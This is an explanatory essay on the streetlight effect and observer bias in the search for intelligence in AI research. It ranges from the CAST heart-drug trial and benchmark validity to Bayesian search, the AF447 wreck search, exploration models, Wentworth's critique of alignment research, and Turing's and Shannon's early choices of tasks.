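# The Streetlight Effect and Observer Bias in the Search for Intelligence in AI Research

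## What are the streetlight effect and observer bias?

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look rather than where the target is likely to be. Observer bias is a systematic error in what an observer records, caused by the observer's own expectations, habits or standards. Both ideas are older than AI research, and most of the quantitative evidence on them comes from medicine. They matter in AI research because researchers cannot observe intelligence directly. Researchers give a system tasks and judge its responses, so they can find only the intelligence that their tasks test for and that they recognise.

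### The joke

The streetlight effect takes its name from a joke about a policeman who finds a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he dropped them there. The drunk says he dropped them in the park, but he is looking under the streetlight because the light is better.

How old the joke is, nobody can say. In one story about Nasreddin, the wise fool of Islamic folklore, he loses a ring in a dark room of his house and goes out to look for it in the yard, where there is more light. The Persian version of that story carries no date. The street version was in print by the 1920s: O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, where a man has lost a $2 bill on Atlantic Avenue and is groping about for it at midnight in Copley Square.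 (The lines O'Toole quotes leave the reader to guess whether he is drunk. Another post in the thread, *Joke*, has a version from a 1945 joke dictionary with an unmistakable drunk, a lamppost and a missing quarter.)

In 1964, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke to make a point about method, which he called "the principle of the drunkard's search". He thought philosophers of science put their effort into polishing a tidy reconstruction of scientific reasoning, when what mattered was whether it helped anyone understand how scientists really reason. He thought behavioural scientists wasted much of their effort in the same way. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later used the same joke to criticise AI research.

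Some people, like the drunk, look where it is easiest to see. *Visual search habits and the spatial structure of scenes* describes an experiment in which participants had to say whether a display of line segments contained a particular target. The segments in one half of the display were so alike that participants could have spotted a target there with their peripheral vision, while those in the other half were jumbled. The efficient strategy was to search the jumbled half, but some participants searched the easy half anyway.

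### The drugs that steadied the heart

In *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*, the science journalist David Freedman (2010) called the failing the streetlight effect, and his example has become the standard one. Cardiologists knew that heart-attack patients with steady heartbeats had the best odds of survival. Drugs that suppressed irregular beats therefore seemed clearly beneficial, and doctors prescribed them widely. The drugs did steady the heartbeat, but they also killed patients.

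The example is sound, but Freedman misstates the numbers. The evidence comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose first results appeared in *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators gave heart-attack survivors one of three drugs, kept the 1,727 patients (75%) whose irregular beats the drug suppressed, and then randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about two and a half. Freedman writes that patients on the drugs were "one-third as likely to pull through", which cannot be right, since 92% of them survived, compared with 97% on placebo; perhaps he inverted the ratio of death rates.

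He also puts the toll at about 56,000 deaths a year. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, compared coronary death rates with drug sales from 1982 to 1991 and found no corresponding rise in deaths. The rate was 126 per 100,000 in 1985, before flecainide reached the market, 110 in 1988, when sales of this class of drugs peaked, and 103 in 1990, after sales had collapsed. They calculated that even 6,000 extra deaths a year would have been visible in the rates. The randomised evidence against the drugs holds whatever the national total was.

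This is a streetlight case because doctors measured the wrong variable accurately. A portable heart monitor counted the irregular beats, and doctors correctly reported that the count had gone down. Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, attributes the appeal of such stand-ins to low risk, since a researcher who studies what is easy to observe can expect to find something.

The drunk in the joke doesn't choose where the streetlight stands, but in research, people with a financial stake can influence which measure is used. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, gives an example from the work of the philosopher Bennett Holman. On Holman's account, the US drug regulator and the manufacturers held a conference to settle whether trials should count deaths or could count suppressed irregular heartbeats, which was cheaper. The cardiologist who led the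 panel had support from drug companies and kept critics of the cheaper measure from getting a proper discussion. The outcome gave the impression that the experts agreed, although they disagreed a good deal.

### Where one looks and what one reports

Khurana classes the streetlight effect as a kind of "observational bias", a name that makes it easy to confuse with observer bias. The streetlight effect is a mistake about where to look, which a researcher can make before observing anything. Observer bias comes later and distorts the record of what was observed. It can affect even a researcher who looks in the right place, just as a man could search the right corner of the park, find his own keys, and reject them because he remembered them as shinier.

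The observer bias entry in *Catalogue of bias*, a series in a journal of evidence-based medicine, defines the term as a systematic discrepancy from the truth in observing and recording. In medicine, it usually occurs when an assessor knows which patients received the new treatment and sees more improvement in them. The entry reports that observer bias can exaggerate a treatment's apparent effect by a third to two-thirds.

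The size of the error depends on how much judgement the observer has to exercise, which matters a good deal for AI. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compared trials whose assessors knew which treatment each patient had received with "blinded" trials, whose assessors did not. When objective and subjective outcomes were combined, the difference was negligible (a ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference). For subjective yes-or-no outcomes the ratio was 0.64, meaning that the unblinded trials made treatments look considerably better. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* makes the same distinction, noting that an unblinded assessor is unlikely to distort a count of deaths from all causes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the certainty of the evidence as only moderate for yes-or-no outcomes compared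 within the same trial, and low for comparisons across different trials.

The two problems also need different remedies. Blinding the assessors would not have protected patients from the heart drugs if the assessors had still only counted heartbeats. And an assessor who sees improvement everywhere will still see it if the trial measures more symptoms.

### Putting numbers on the two errors

AI researchers look for intelligence mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K. Its makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, so they collected grade-school word problems. A system scores a point when its answer exactly matches the correct one. How well these problems measure mathematical reasoning is a question of construct validity, the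 degree to which a test measures the general ability its makers say it measures.

Hittner, Hoogesteijn and colleagues (2019), in *The Third Cognitive Revolution*, use the streetlight joke to ask whether researchers measure what needs measuring or what is easy to measure. In one of their examples, researchers judged influenza vaccines for years by an antibody in the blood, because blood is easy to take, although protection depends mainly on a different antibody in the nose.

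Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI with broad rather than task-specific ability. Definitions differ on how broad it must be and on what counts as an ability. Suppose it consists of ten equally important abilities, and testers have tests for only four. A system that scores 90% on those four earns 36 points out of 100 (0.4 × 90). The six untested abilities could add anywhere from 0 to 60 points, so the system's overall score lies between 36% and 96%.

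The range is 60 points wide because six of the ten abilities are untested, and the score on the four tests doesn't affect its width. If the system improves from 90% to 100% on those tests, the range shifts to between 40% and 100% but stays 60 points wide, so scores can keep rising without revealing anything about the other six abilities. A test for a fifth ability would narrow the range, as would a good reason to believe that the tested and untested abilities rise and fall together. If the six untested abilities were also at 90%, the overall score would be 90%, and anyone who had read the four-test result as a measure of the whole would have been right.

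Ten is a realistic number. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026), working at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. *A Definition of AGI* uses ten domains from a well-established theory of human cognition to assess whether a system matches a well-educated adult. The equal weights are the artificial part of the example.

A tester who can look everywhere but judges imperfectly illustrates observer bias. Suppose this tester checks 100 abilities, recognising 80% of those that are present and wrongly reporting 10% of those that are absent. If half are present, the tester finds 40 of the 50, adds 5 that are absent, and reports 45%. This is close to the true 50% because the misses and false alarms partly cancel, but it makes the tester look more accurate than they are, since 15 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

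The same tester, with fixed habits of judgement, overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. The tester credits a system that has none of the abilities with 10% of them, and a system that has all of them with 80%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when a system has a third of the abilities, so the tester overrates systems with fewer than that and underrates systems with more.

Someone who knew the two error rates could recover the true figure. Subtracting the 10 points of false alarms from the reported 45% and dividing by 0.7 (the gap between 80% and 10%) gives 50%. But measuring the error rates requires a set of systems whose abilities are already known by some other means.

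Adding more benchmarks does not correct for an ability that every benchmark leaves out, or for a habit of judgement that all the testers share. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to the common practice of reporting a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself, but also suggests that many separate measurements should improve the estimate by the law of large numbers. That seems right for accidental errors, since a wrongly marked answer in one benchmark is unlikely to recur in the next.

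### Why intelligence is easy to misjudge

Doctors discovered the problem with the heart drugs because they could check the drugs' effect on heartbeat against deaths. Deaths are hard to dispute or misrecord, so counting them showed that heartbeat was the wrong variable and left little room for anyone's hopes to bias the result. Researchers have no such check for intelligence. They cannot measure it directly, as Bean and colleagues point out, and have to use proxies. The same problem affects narrower concepts. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested.

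Psychologists have long dealt with this situation. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that construct validity needs investigation whenever "no criterion or universe of content" is fully adequate to define the quality in question. A criterion is an independent measure to compare the test with, and a universe of content is the full range of tasks that make up the quality. The worked examples above need both. With an accepted universe of content, testers could say they had covered four of ten abilities, rather than four of an unknown number. With an accepted criterion, they could find out how often they miss an ability or imagine one.

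General AI has neither. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence from the technical literature. It also recalls the 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announces Google DeepMind's ten-faculty framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) still cite a lack of empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence.

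Researchers can still develop a good measure when they start without a criterion. Cronbach and Meehl's best example is temperature, which people first judged only by touch. A column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness, but it rose and fell roughly as things felt hotter and colder, different observers read it alike, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat. By then touch, the original standard, was only minor evidence, and people trusted the thermometer when the two disagreed.

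Intelligence tests for children went through part of the same development. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgement, and would have dropped it otherwise. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would trust a child's score of 135 even if three teachers complained that the child was stupid, and would ask what had distorted the teachers' view. Observers already agree on AI benchmark scores, often because a program does the marking. But benchmarks have no counterpart to the kinetic theory, and researchers have no settled way to decide whether to correct the score or the opinion when a system scores high but an experienced user thinks poorly of it.

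## When is it a mistake to search where the light is good?

The drunk in the joke is wrong to search under the streetlight because he knows he dropped his keys in the park. Researchers seldom know where the thing they want is, but they have a guess, and a rough idea of how likely they would be to notice it in each place. Those two estimates are enough to work out where to look first and when to move on.

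### One searcher

Suppose the keys are under the lamp with probability 0.2 and in the park with probability 0.8. One look in the right place finds them with probability 0.9 under the lamp and 0.1 in the park, where it is dark. The first look therefore succeeds with probability 0.18 under the lamp (0.2 × 0.9) and 0.08 in the park (0.8 × 0.1). The searcher should start under the lamp, even though the keys are probably in the park.

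If that look fails, the searcher can update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. There was a 0.02 chance that the keys were under the lamp and the searcher would miss them (0.2 × 0.1), and a 0.8 chance that they were in the park. Dividing each by their sum, 0.82, gives a probability of 0.024 that the keys are under the lamp and 0.976 that they are in the park. A second look under the lamp would now succeed with probability 0.022, and a look in the park with probability 0.098. With these numbers, starting under the lamp is not a mistake, but the searcher should go to the park once the first look fails.

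A failed look in the park is only weak evidence that the keys are elsewhere, since the searcher would probably have missed them even if they were there. The best plan is therefore to look fifteen times in the park before trying the lamp again. Someone who only ever looks under the lamp has at most a one in five chance of finding the keys, and nearly all of that chance is used up after two looks.

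When looks also differ in how long they take, the general rule is to multiply the chance that the object is in a place by the chance that a look there would spot it, divide by the time the look takes, and search the place with the highest result. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) credits this solution to David Blackwell, whose work appeared in someone else's 1964 paper, and to Black, who found it independently in 1965. In the example, after one failed look under the lamp, the park is the better choice unless a look in the park takes more than about 4.4 times as long as one under the lamp.

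It makes sense to search under the lamp first as long as there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the keys are there. The drunk thinks there is no chance, so better light gives him no reason to search there.

Search planners do the same arithmetic at sea. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard, within 40 nautical miles of its last known position. Two ships first listened for the beacons on its flight recorders. This was sensible because a working beacon is much easier to detect than a wreck, and the batteries would last only about a month. The ships heard nothing, and two sonar searches of the seabed also failed. The second sonar search started in a rectangle that oceanographers had given a 95% chance of containing the wreck.

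The French investigators then asked Stone, Keller and colleagues for a new map. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes how they made it. They combined three rough accounts of where the plane might have come down: anywhere in the circle, close to the last known position (as in nine earlier accidents), or where the drift of the recovered bodies suggested. They distributed 75,000 points over the map based on these accounts, then reduced the weight of each point according to how likely the failed searches were to have found a wreck there. The next search used their map and found the wreck within a week, near the centre of the circle.

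*Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) tentatively infers from the published maps that the ships listening for beacons had probably already passed over the crash site. It points out that analysts who treated the searched area as empty would have ruled out the place where the wreck lay. A searcher who trusts the light completely makes the opposite mistake from the drunk's, ruling out the lit area after one failed search and never returning to it.

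### Many searchers

A lone searcher who finds nothing under the lamp has a reason to leave, but leaving is harder when the lamp shows something fairly good and a whole group can see it. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues modeled this situation in the working paper *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024, revised June 2025), then looked for the effect in an experiment and in forty years of genetics research.

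In the model, each project has a low, medium or high value. The agents know how common each value is, but not which projects have it, and there are at least as many agents as projects. The agents take turns choosing a project, and then everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth. They then choose again, and each agent's reward is the total value of its two choices. Any number of agents can choose the same project, and each gets the project's full value.

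In a simple example, five agents choose among five projects over two rounds. Each project is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 30 with probability 0.2 and 100 with probability 0.1, so an untried one is worth 16 on average. If nobody knows anything at the start, the agents spread out and try all five. In the second round they all move to the best project they have found. It is worth 100 with probability 0.41 (1 − 0.9⁵) and 30 with probability 0.42, so it is worth 53.6 on average. Each agent therefore expects 69.6 over the two rounds.

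Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one of the projects is worth 30. An agent who tries an unknown project instead gives up 14 on average in the first round (30 − 16). In return, the agent has a 0.1 chance of finding a project worth 100, which would earn an extra 70 in the second round, or 7 on average. Since 14 is more than 7, the agent stays with the known project, and so does everyone else. Each gets 60, and nobody finds the project worth 100, if there is one.

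| What everyone knows at the start | Average reward per agent | Chance that the group finds a project worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.6 | 41% |
| One project is worth 0 | 62.9 | 34% |
| One project is worth 30 | 60 | 0% |
| One project is worth 30, but four agents try the others anyway | 72.9 | 34% |
| One project is worth 100 | 200 | 100% |

Each agent is choosing sensibly, and the information could still help the group. If four of them tried the unknown projects anyway, the group would do better than with no information at all. But an agent who explores bears the whole loss of 14, while all five agents share the benefit, with an expected gain of 7 each, or 35 in total. Each would therefore rather let someone else explore, which economists call free-riding. A lone agent facing the same projects would do better knowing about the medium one, getting 60 instead of about 43.

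If the chance of a medium project is 0.2, the trap occurs only when the chance of a high one is between about 7.5% and 14%. Above that range, agents explore for selfish reasons. Below it, the group does better with the known project than it would have done with no information. The trap also depends on the game being short. With a third round, the selfish gain from exploring would rise to 14 and equal the cost, and with a fourth it would exceed the cost, though each agent would still prefer someone else to go first. A researcher on a two-year contract may well have too few rounds left to gain from exploring, even if the field as a whole has many.

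### Gems and genes

To test whether people behave like this, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran the game online in December 2024 with 180 participants. Groups of five searched five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of containing a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. In some rounds, the experimenters showed everyone what one mountain contained.

Showing a group a ruby lowered its earnings by about 5% and the share of unknown mountains it explored by 39 percentage points. In rounds with a diamond, it lowered the chance of finding the diamond by 56 percentage points. (The paper's text has 56%, but its results table is in percentage points. The difference is small because groups with no information found a diamond about as often as groups that were shown one.) Showing a topaz had no significant effect.

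The participants were bolder than the model's agents, who would never have found a diamond after seeing a ruby. Earnings fell only slightly because rubies pay reasonably well. When the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11, the model's agents would have earned about 13 each with no information and about 12 after seeing a ruby. The missed diamond is more worrying for science, where a discovery stays useful long after the equivalent of the second round.

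Genetics looks much like this game. Humans have more than 19,000 protein-coding genes, any of which might cause a given disease, and researchers can read one another's results. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, which leaves patients with very little HDL cholesterol. Researchers followed that lead for years and didn't identify the gene responsible, ABCA1, until 1999. The early leads for Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, were all weak. Researchers searched more widely and had found the right gene by 1991.

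Two diseases are too few to prove much, so Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database that scores every published link between a gene and a disease by the strength of the evidence. They counted the top 10% of links as breakthroughs and the next 30% as medium. They then compared diseases whose best link before 2000 was medium with diseases whose best link was weak.

In their introduction, they report that the diseases with a medium early link, in a sample of 3,864, were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough and waited 2.8 years longer for one. Their main analysis covers 5,519 diseases and finds smaller effects of 10.5 points and 1.7 years. Perhaps the introduction still has numbers from an earlier draft. The smaller effects match the results tables, so they are safer to rely on.

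An alternative explanation is that some diseases have no strong gene to find. To address this, the economists looked for something that would steer researchers towards medium genes by accident. Many human genes have a counterpart in laboratory mice, where experiments are cheaper, and these genes appear in the literature 2.6 years earlier than others. The share of them that are medium varies by disease. Tangier disease has 27 candidate genes with a mouse counterpart, 7 of them medium, while Gardner syndrome has 23, only 2 of them medium. This share is what economists call an instrumental variable, and it helps to isolate cause and effect if it influences breakthroughs only through what researchers happened to find first.

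This method gives very large estimates, with breakthroughs becoming 60 percentage points less likely and taking 16 years longer. These can't be the effect of a medium lead compared with a weak one, because the comparison group also includes diseases that had a breakthrough before 2000. Those diseases make up 58% of the sample and automatically count as successes. The instrument is also open to doubt. If most of a disease's convenient genes are medium, fewer of them can be strong, so there may be less to discover regardless of which genes researchers look at first.

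The timing is more persuasive. After researchers found the first medium link for a disease, the number of new genes they explored each year fell by 24% relative to the average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. Among diseases for which researchers eventually found a strong gene, they took longer to find it if they had found a medium link before 2000, and a lack of strong genes does not easily explain that delay.

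### Does competition prevent it?

In the model, people are less likely to fall into the trap when latecomers earn less. In one version of the experiment, only the first three players to choose a mountain earned anything from it. Showing a ruby then lowered the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points instead of 56 and had no clear effect on earnings. When only the first player to choose a mountain earned anything, the effect disappeared, which was almost inevitable because the five players had five mountains and no reason to share one.

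The genetic evidence on competition is weaker than it first appears. Hoelzemann and colleagues report that a medium lead reduced breakthroughs by 16.5 points among the diseases with the fewest researchers and had no significant effect among those with the most. But the estimate for the second group is a reduction of 4.4 points with a standard error of 15, which is compatible with both no effect and a reduction of more than 16.5 points. The estimated delays are also nearly the same, at 2.5 years for the diseases with the fewest researchers and 2.3 years for those with the most.

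The model predicts little streetlighting in a field as competitive as AI research, but this depends on what the competitors are competing for. In the experiment, everyone wanted diamonds and could recognise one. AI companies competing for the top score on a benchmark have a strong reason to try new methods, since coming second earns much less attention, but they have much less reason to look for abilities that the benchmark leaves out. A familiar benchmark can therefore have the same effect as the medium project, even when competition is strong.

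The model's account of who bears the burden of exploring does seem to fit AI research. A researcher who designs a test for some unmeasured ability may give up a year to do it, and everyone else can then use the test. Other parts of the model fit less well. Free-riding requires public results, and companies can keep theirs private, which gives each of them more reason to explore for itself. The model's agents also learn exactly what a project is worth by trying it once. AI researchers can't judge a research direction that precisely, and those who mistake a medium-value project for a high-value one will stay with it however large the reward for exploring.

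### Working in the light on purpose

The linguist Noam Chomsky once compared science to the drunk under the lamppost and added that it has no other choice. In the search example, there is no point in searching a place where the chance of spotting the thing is zero, however likely it is to be there. Chomsky made a milder version of the remark to Katz (2012), in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*. He said it makes sense that people study what they know how to study, but it is worth asking whether they are aiming in the right direction.

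A better defence is that the searcher can use the light to build tools for searching in the dark. *In Defense of the Streetlight*, a 2019 blog post by a theoretical physicist, concedes that physicists in the author's field spend most of their time on a theory they know can't describe the real world. The post compares them to someone who wants night-vision goggles for searching the park and builds them under the lamp, because in the dark they would drop the screws. The first pair may well fail in the park, having been tested only in the light, but by then the maker knows how to build goggles and can adjust them.

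In the search example, suppose the searcher has already failed once under the lamp and has time for ten more looks. Ten looks in the park would find the keys with probability 0.64. If the searcher instead spends half the time building goggles that raise the chance per look from 0.1 to 0.5, the remaining five looks find the keys with probability 0.95. The goggles are worth building if they raise the chance per look above 0.19. If they turn out to work only under the lamp, the searcher has just five unaided looks in the park, and the probability falls to 0.40.

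So this defence depends on whether methods developed on easy problems work on the hard ones. The physicist doesn't claim that they always do, and grants that scientists sometimes trick themselves into solving an easy problem when they need to solve a hard one. (Weizenbaum, who used the joke against AI research, accepted a qualified form of the defence himself.)

Researchers who search where the light is good for long enough may also lose sight of what they were looking for. Chomsky worried about this in the same interview. He imagined replacing the physics department with a huge computer that analysed endless video of what happens outside the window. The computer would predict what happens next outside the window better than any physicist could, and it would be a success by that standard, but it wouldn't provide the understanding physicists want. He thought that statistical work on language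 had the same fault, and that we learn nothing about language by approximating a mass of text more and more closely.

Engineers have since built today's language models by training them to predict text. The usefulness of these models is compatible with Chomsky's complaint, because he had granted that the statistical approach could be useful and denied only that it explained anything. Whether AI researchers were searching in the right place depends on whether they were looking for a machine that can use language or a theory of how language works.

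### What an accusation has to show

Accusing other people of searching under a streetlight is justified only if the accuser has some reason to think that the keys are elsewhere and that a search there has a reasonable chance of finding them.

Chomsky offered such a reason when he told Katz that neuroscientists might be looking at "the wrong lamp post". He was drawing on the work of the cognitive neuroscientist Randy Gallistel. Ants keep track of the path they have walked, and bees navigate by the position of the sun. Gallistel argues that both abilities require computation, which needs a physical means of writing information to memory and reading it back. He thinks neuroscientists who study how connections between cells grow stronger won't find this mechanism because they are looking for something else. Chomsky admitted that few neuroscientists agree. Gallistel may be wrong, but he gives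 a reason to search elsewhere and says what to search for.

People may search mostly where the light is good for reasons other than the light, so a test for the streetlight effect needs a fair comparison. On the website PubPeer, researchers comment on published papers, often to point out faults such as duplicated images. *Streetlight effect in post publication peer review* compared 51,882 papers discussed on the site with a general index of about 157 million. Within the same discipline, open-access papers were on average 16% less common on PubPeer than in the index, which doesn't suggest that commenters favour papers that are free to read. Open-access journals were 33% more common on PubPeer when all disciplines were combined, but only because its users mostly discuss medicine and biology, where open access is more usual.

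John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, made a much broader accusation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He wrote that most people in the field work on problems because they are easy, when they should work on the ones humanity's survival might depend on.

His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. After a few months, she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for a human to judge. He produces some small but tangible results, feels he is making progress and keeps his funding. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain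 will be working on easy problems.

Wentworth adds a second explanation, which he calls "flinching away". Another newcomer, Carol, glimpses the core difficulty in Alice's problem, sees no way to begin and turns to something easier within seconds. She justifies the switch only afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier version is a useful step or that future AI systems will do the hard part. Wentworth blames the field's recruitment from university clubs, and would rather have people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, in a community mostly separate from the existing one.

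The selection story is plausible, but it can't show that researchers are working on the wrong problems. Wentworth himself notes that selection favours easy work whether or not it is the right work, so we would expect a field full of easy work in either case, and finding one is no evidence that the field has gone wrong. The story does undermine the argument that so many clever people wouldn't be working on these problems unless the problems were promising.

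Flinching is harder still to assess. Wentworth says that someone who flinches will always find another rationalisation, which leaves Carol no way to show that her reasons are good. When he published the post, two commenters disagreed about how common flinching was, each with at most anecdotal evidence. One doubted that it was common, since people in the field win credit for pointing out new difficulties. The other replied that researchers used to admit openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to earn a living.

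Wentworth mostly assumes that the keys are elsewhere and refers readers to other posts for the argument. One of the commenters who challenged this estimated that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the main problem, and said that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to talk those researchers out of it. Wentworth replied that when he explains why an approach can't solve the problem, people tend to agree but say it may still be a useful part of some larger solution. He objected that fitting into a larger solution is a demanding requirement, which they have done nothing to meet. His test is whether the work will still be relevant once the rest of the problem has been solved.

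Another commenter recalled the language and vision researchers who insisted that neural networks captured only the surface of intelligence and that making them bigger was not progress. They too accused others of avoiding the real problem, and their position became increasingly hard to defend. The same commenter noted that researchers at first paid little attention to some of the papers that mattered most in this history. The precedent should make accusers less confident, but it also supports Wentworth's complaint that popularity is a poor guide to value.

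The best argument for treating alignment as a special case came from a commenter who shared much of Wentworth's view. The commenter thought the field would eventually solve the problem by moving from one streetlight to the next, as sciences often do, but that AI is advancing too fast for that. The search arithmetic supports only half of this argument. With time for just two looks, the best plan in the original example is one under the lamp and one in the park, which finds the keys with probability 0.26, while two looks in the park find them with probability 0.15. A deadline doesn't make dark places more promising, but it does weaken the case for building goggles, because a searcher with five looks left can't use all five to build them.

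On interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, Wentworth and his critics disagree mostly about how much time is left. He agreed that this research might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems of alignment if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

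## Why did AI research first look for intelligence in chess, proofs and conversation?

The founders of AI research chose tasks that an early computer could attempt and that educated people already took as signs of a good mind. They chose partly for convenience, and some of them said so. Before most of them had begun, the British mathematician Alan Turing had also noticed that whether anyone sees intelligence in a machine depends partly on the observer.

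### Turing's "emotional concept"

In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether something strikes us as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them has worked out its rules.

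Turing suggested a small experiment. A poor chess player sits in one room and exchanges moves with an opponent in another. The opponent is either a second poor player or a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules with pencil and paper, since programmable computers were hard to come by in 1948. Turing thought the first player might find it hard to tell which opponent he was facing, and said he had tried a rougher version of the experiment himself.

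Two years later, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the chess with typed conversation, in what is now called the Turing test. An interrogator questions a person and a computer, and the computer does well if it fools the interrogator as often as a man would when pretending to be a woman.

Most readers have taken Turing's test to be behaviourist, meaning that a machine is intelligent if it behaves as though it is. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot disagrees in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020). She points out that a behaviourist has no need to fool anyone and could more simply give the machine a series of tasks and mark the answers. An interrogator who is fooled may only be gullible. Turing's 1948 remark also implies that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, because behaviour is a property of the machine.

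She thinks Turing treated intelligence as what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept. The usual example is colour. On one theory, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On her reading, Turing held that a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a computer that fails may still be intelligent. It also excludes AI experts as judges.

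She also rejects the philosopher James Moor's view that passing the test is good evidence of the right processes inside the machine. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing agreed that the judge isn't allowed to look behind the scenes. He added that as soon as we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot infers that there is no observer-independent fact about a machine's intelligence for a test to gather evidence about. But in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, Proudfoot (2014) notes that only the judgments of normal observers in normal conditions count, and that Turing made the verdict depend partly on the machine's own properties.

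The choice between these readings affects what observer bias can mean. If Proudfoot is right, the average interrogator's reaction is part of what makes the machine intelligent, so in a fair game that interrogator can't be wrong about whether it is. But Turing may only have been describing how people credit things with intelligence, in which case his remark describes an observer bias, a habit of giving too little credit to whatever we understand. His 1948 wording slightly favors this second reading, since he wrote about what we "regard" as intelligent and are tempted to "imagine". In 1950, he also granted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine can pass anyway.

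### What typed conversation left out

The interrogator in Turing's game can't see, touch or hear the players. Turing considered this an advantage because it separated physical from intellectual capacities. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he didn't want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty competition or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator can't demand a demonstration.

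Within that limit, the game covers a wide range of abilities. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. The player declines to write the sonnet and, after thirty seconds, gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621 instead of 105,721. A machine that added instantly and correctly would give itself away and lose. The game leaves out whatever people can do but can't put into words, such as catching a ball, because the interrogator can only ask about it.

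Turing also had practical reasons. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) collects them from the 1948 report in *Intelligence Without Reason*. Turing considered building a whole artificial man out of television cameras, microphones and loudspeakers, but thought this would be a "tremendous undertaking" and that the result would still have no contact with "food, sex, sport". Language learning attracted him, but it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. He settled on games and code-breaking because they "require little contact with the outside world".

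Turing deliberately searched where the light was good, which was sensible in 1948, when a walking, seeing machine had almost no chance of success. But at the end of his 1950 paper, he described two ways to begin. Researchers could start with something abstract, such as chess, or they could give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child. He didn't know which was right and thought they should try both. Brooks complains that they chose chess and almost entirely ignored the alternative.

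### Clear rules and a clear win

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, admitted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that a chess program might have no practical importance. He hoped it would help with other problems, including translation, routing telephone calls and logical deduction. Chess appealed to him because it has exact rules and an exact goal, is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and has separate moves that suit a digital computer. People also generally believed that playing well required thinking, so a good chess machine would force them either to admit that thinking could be mechanical or "to further restrict our concept" of it.

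No machine can play by examining every possible game. A player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10¹²⁰. At a million a second, Shannon wrote, the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. (This is true but modest. The division gives about 10¹⁰⁶.)

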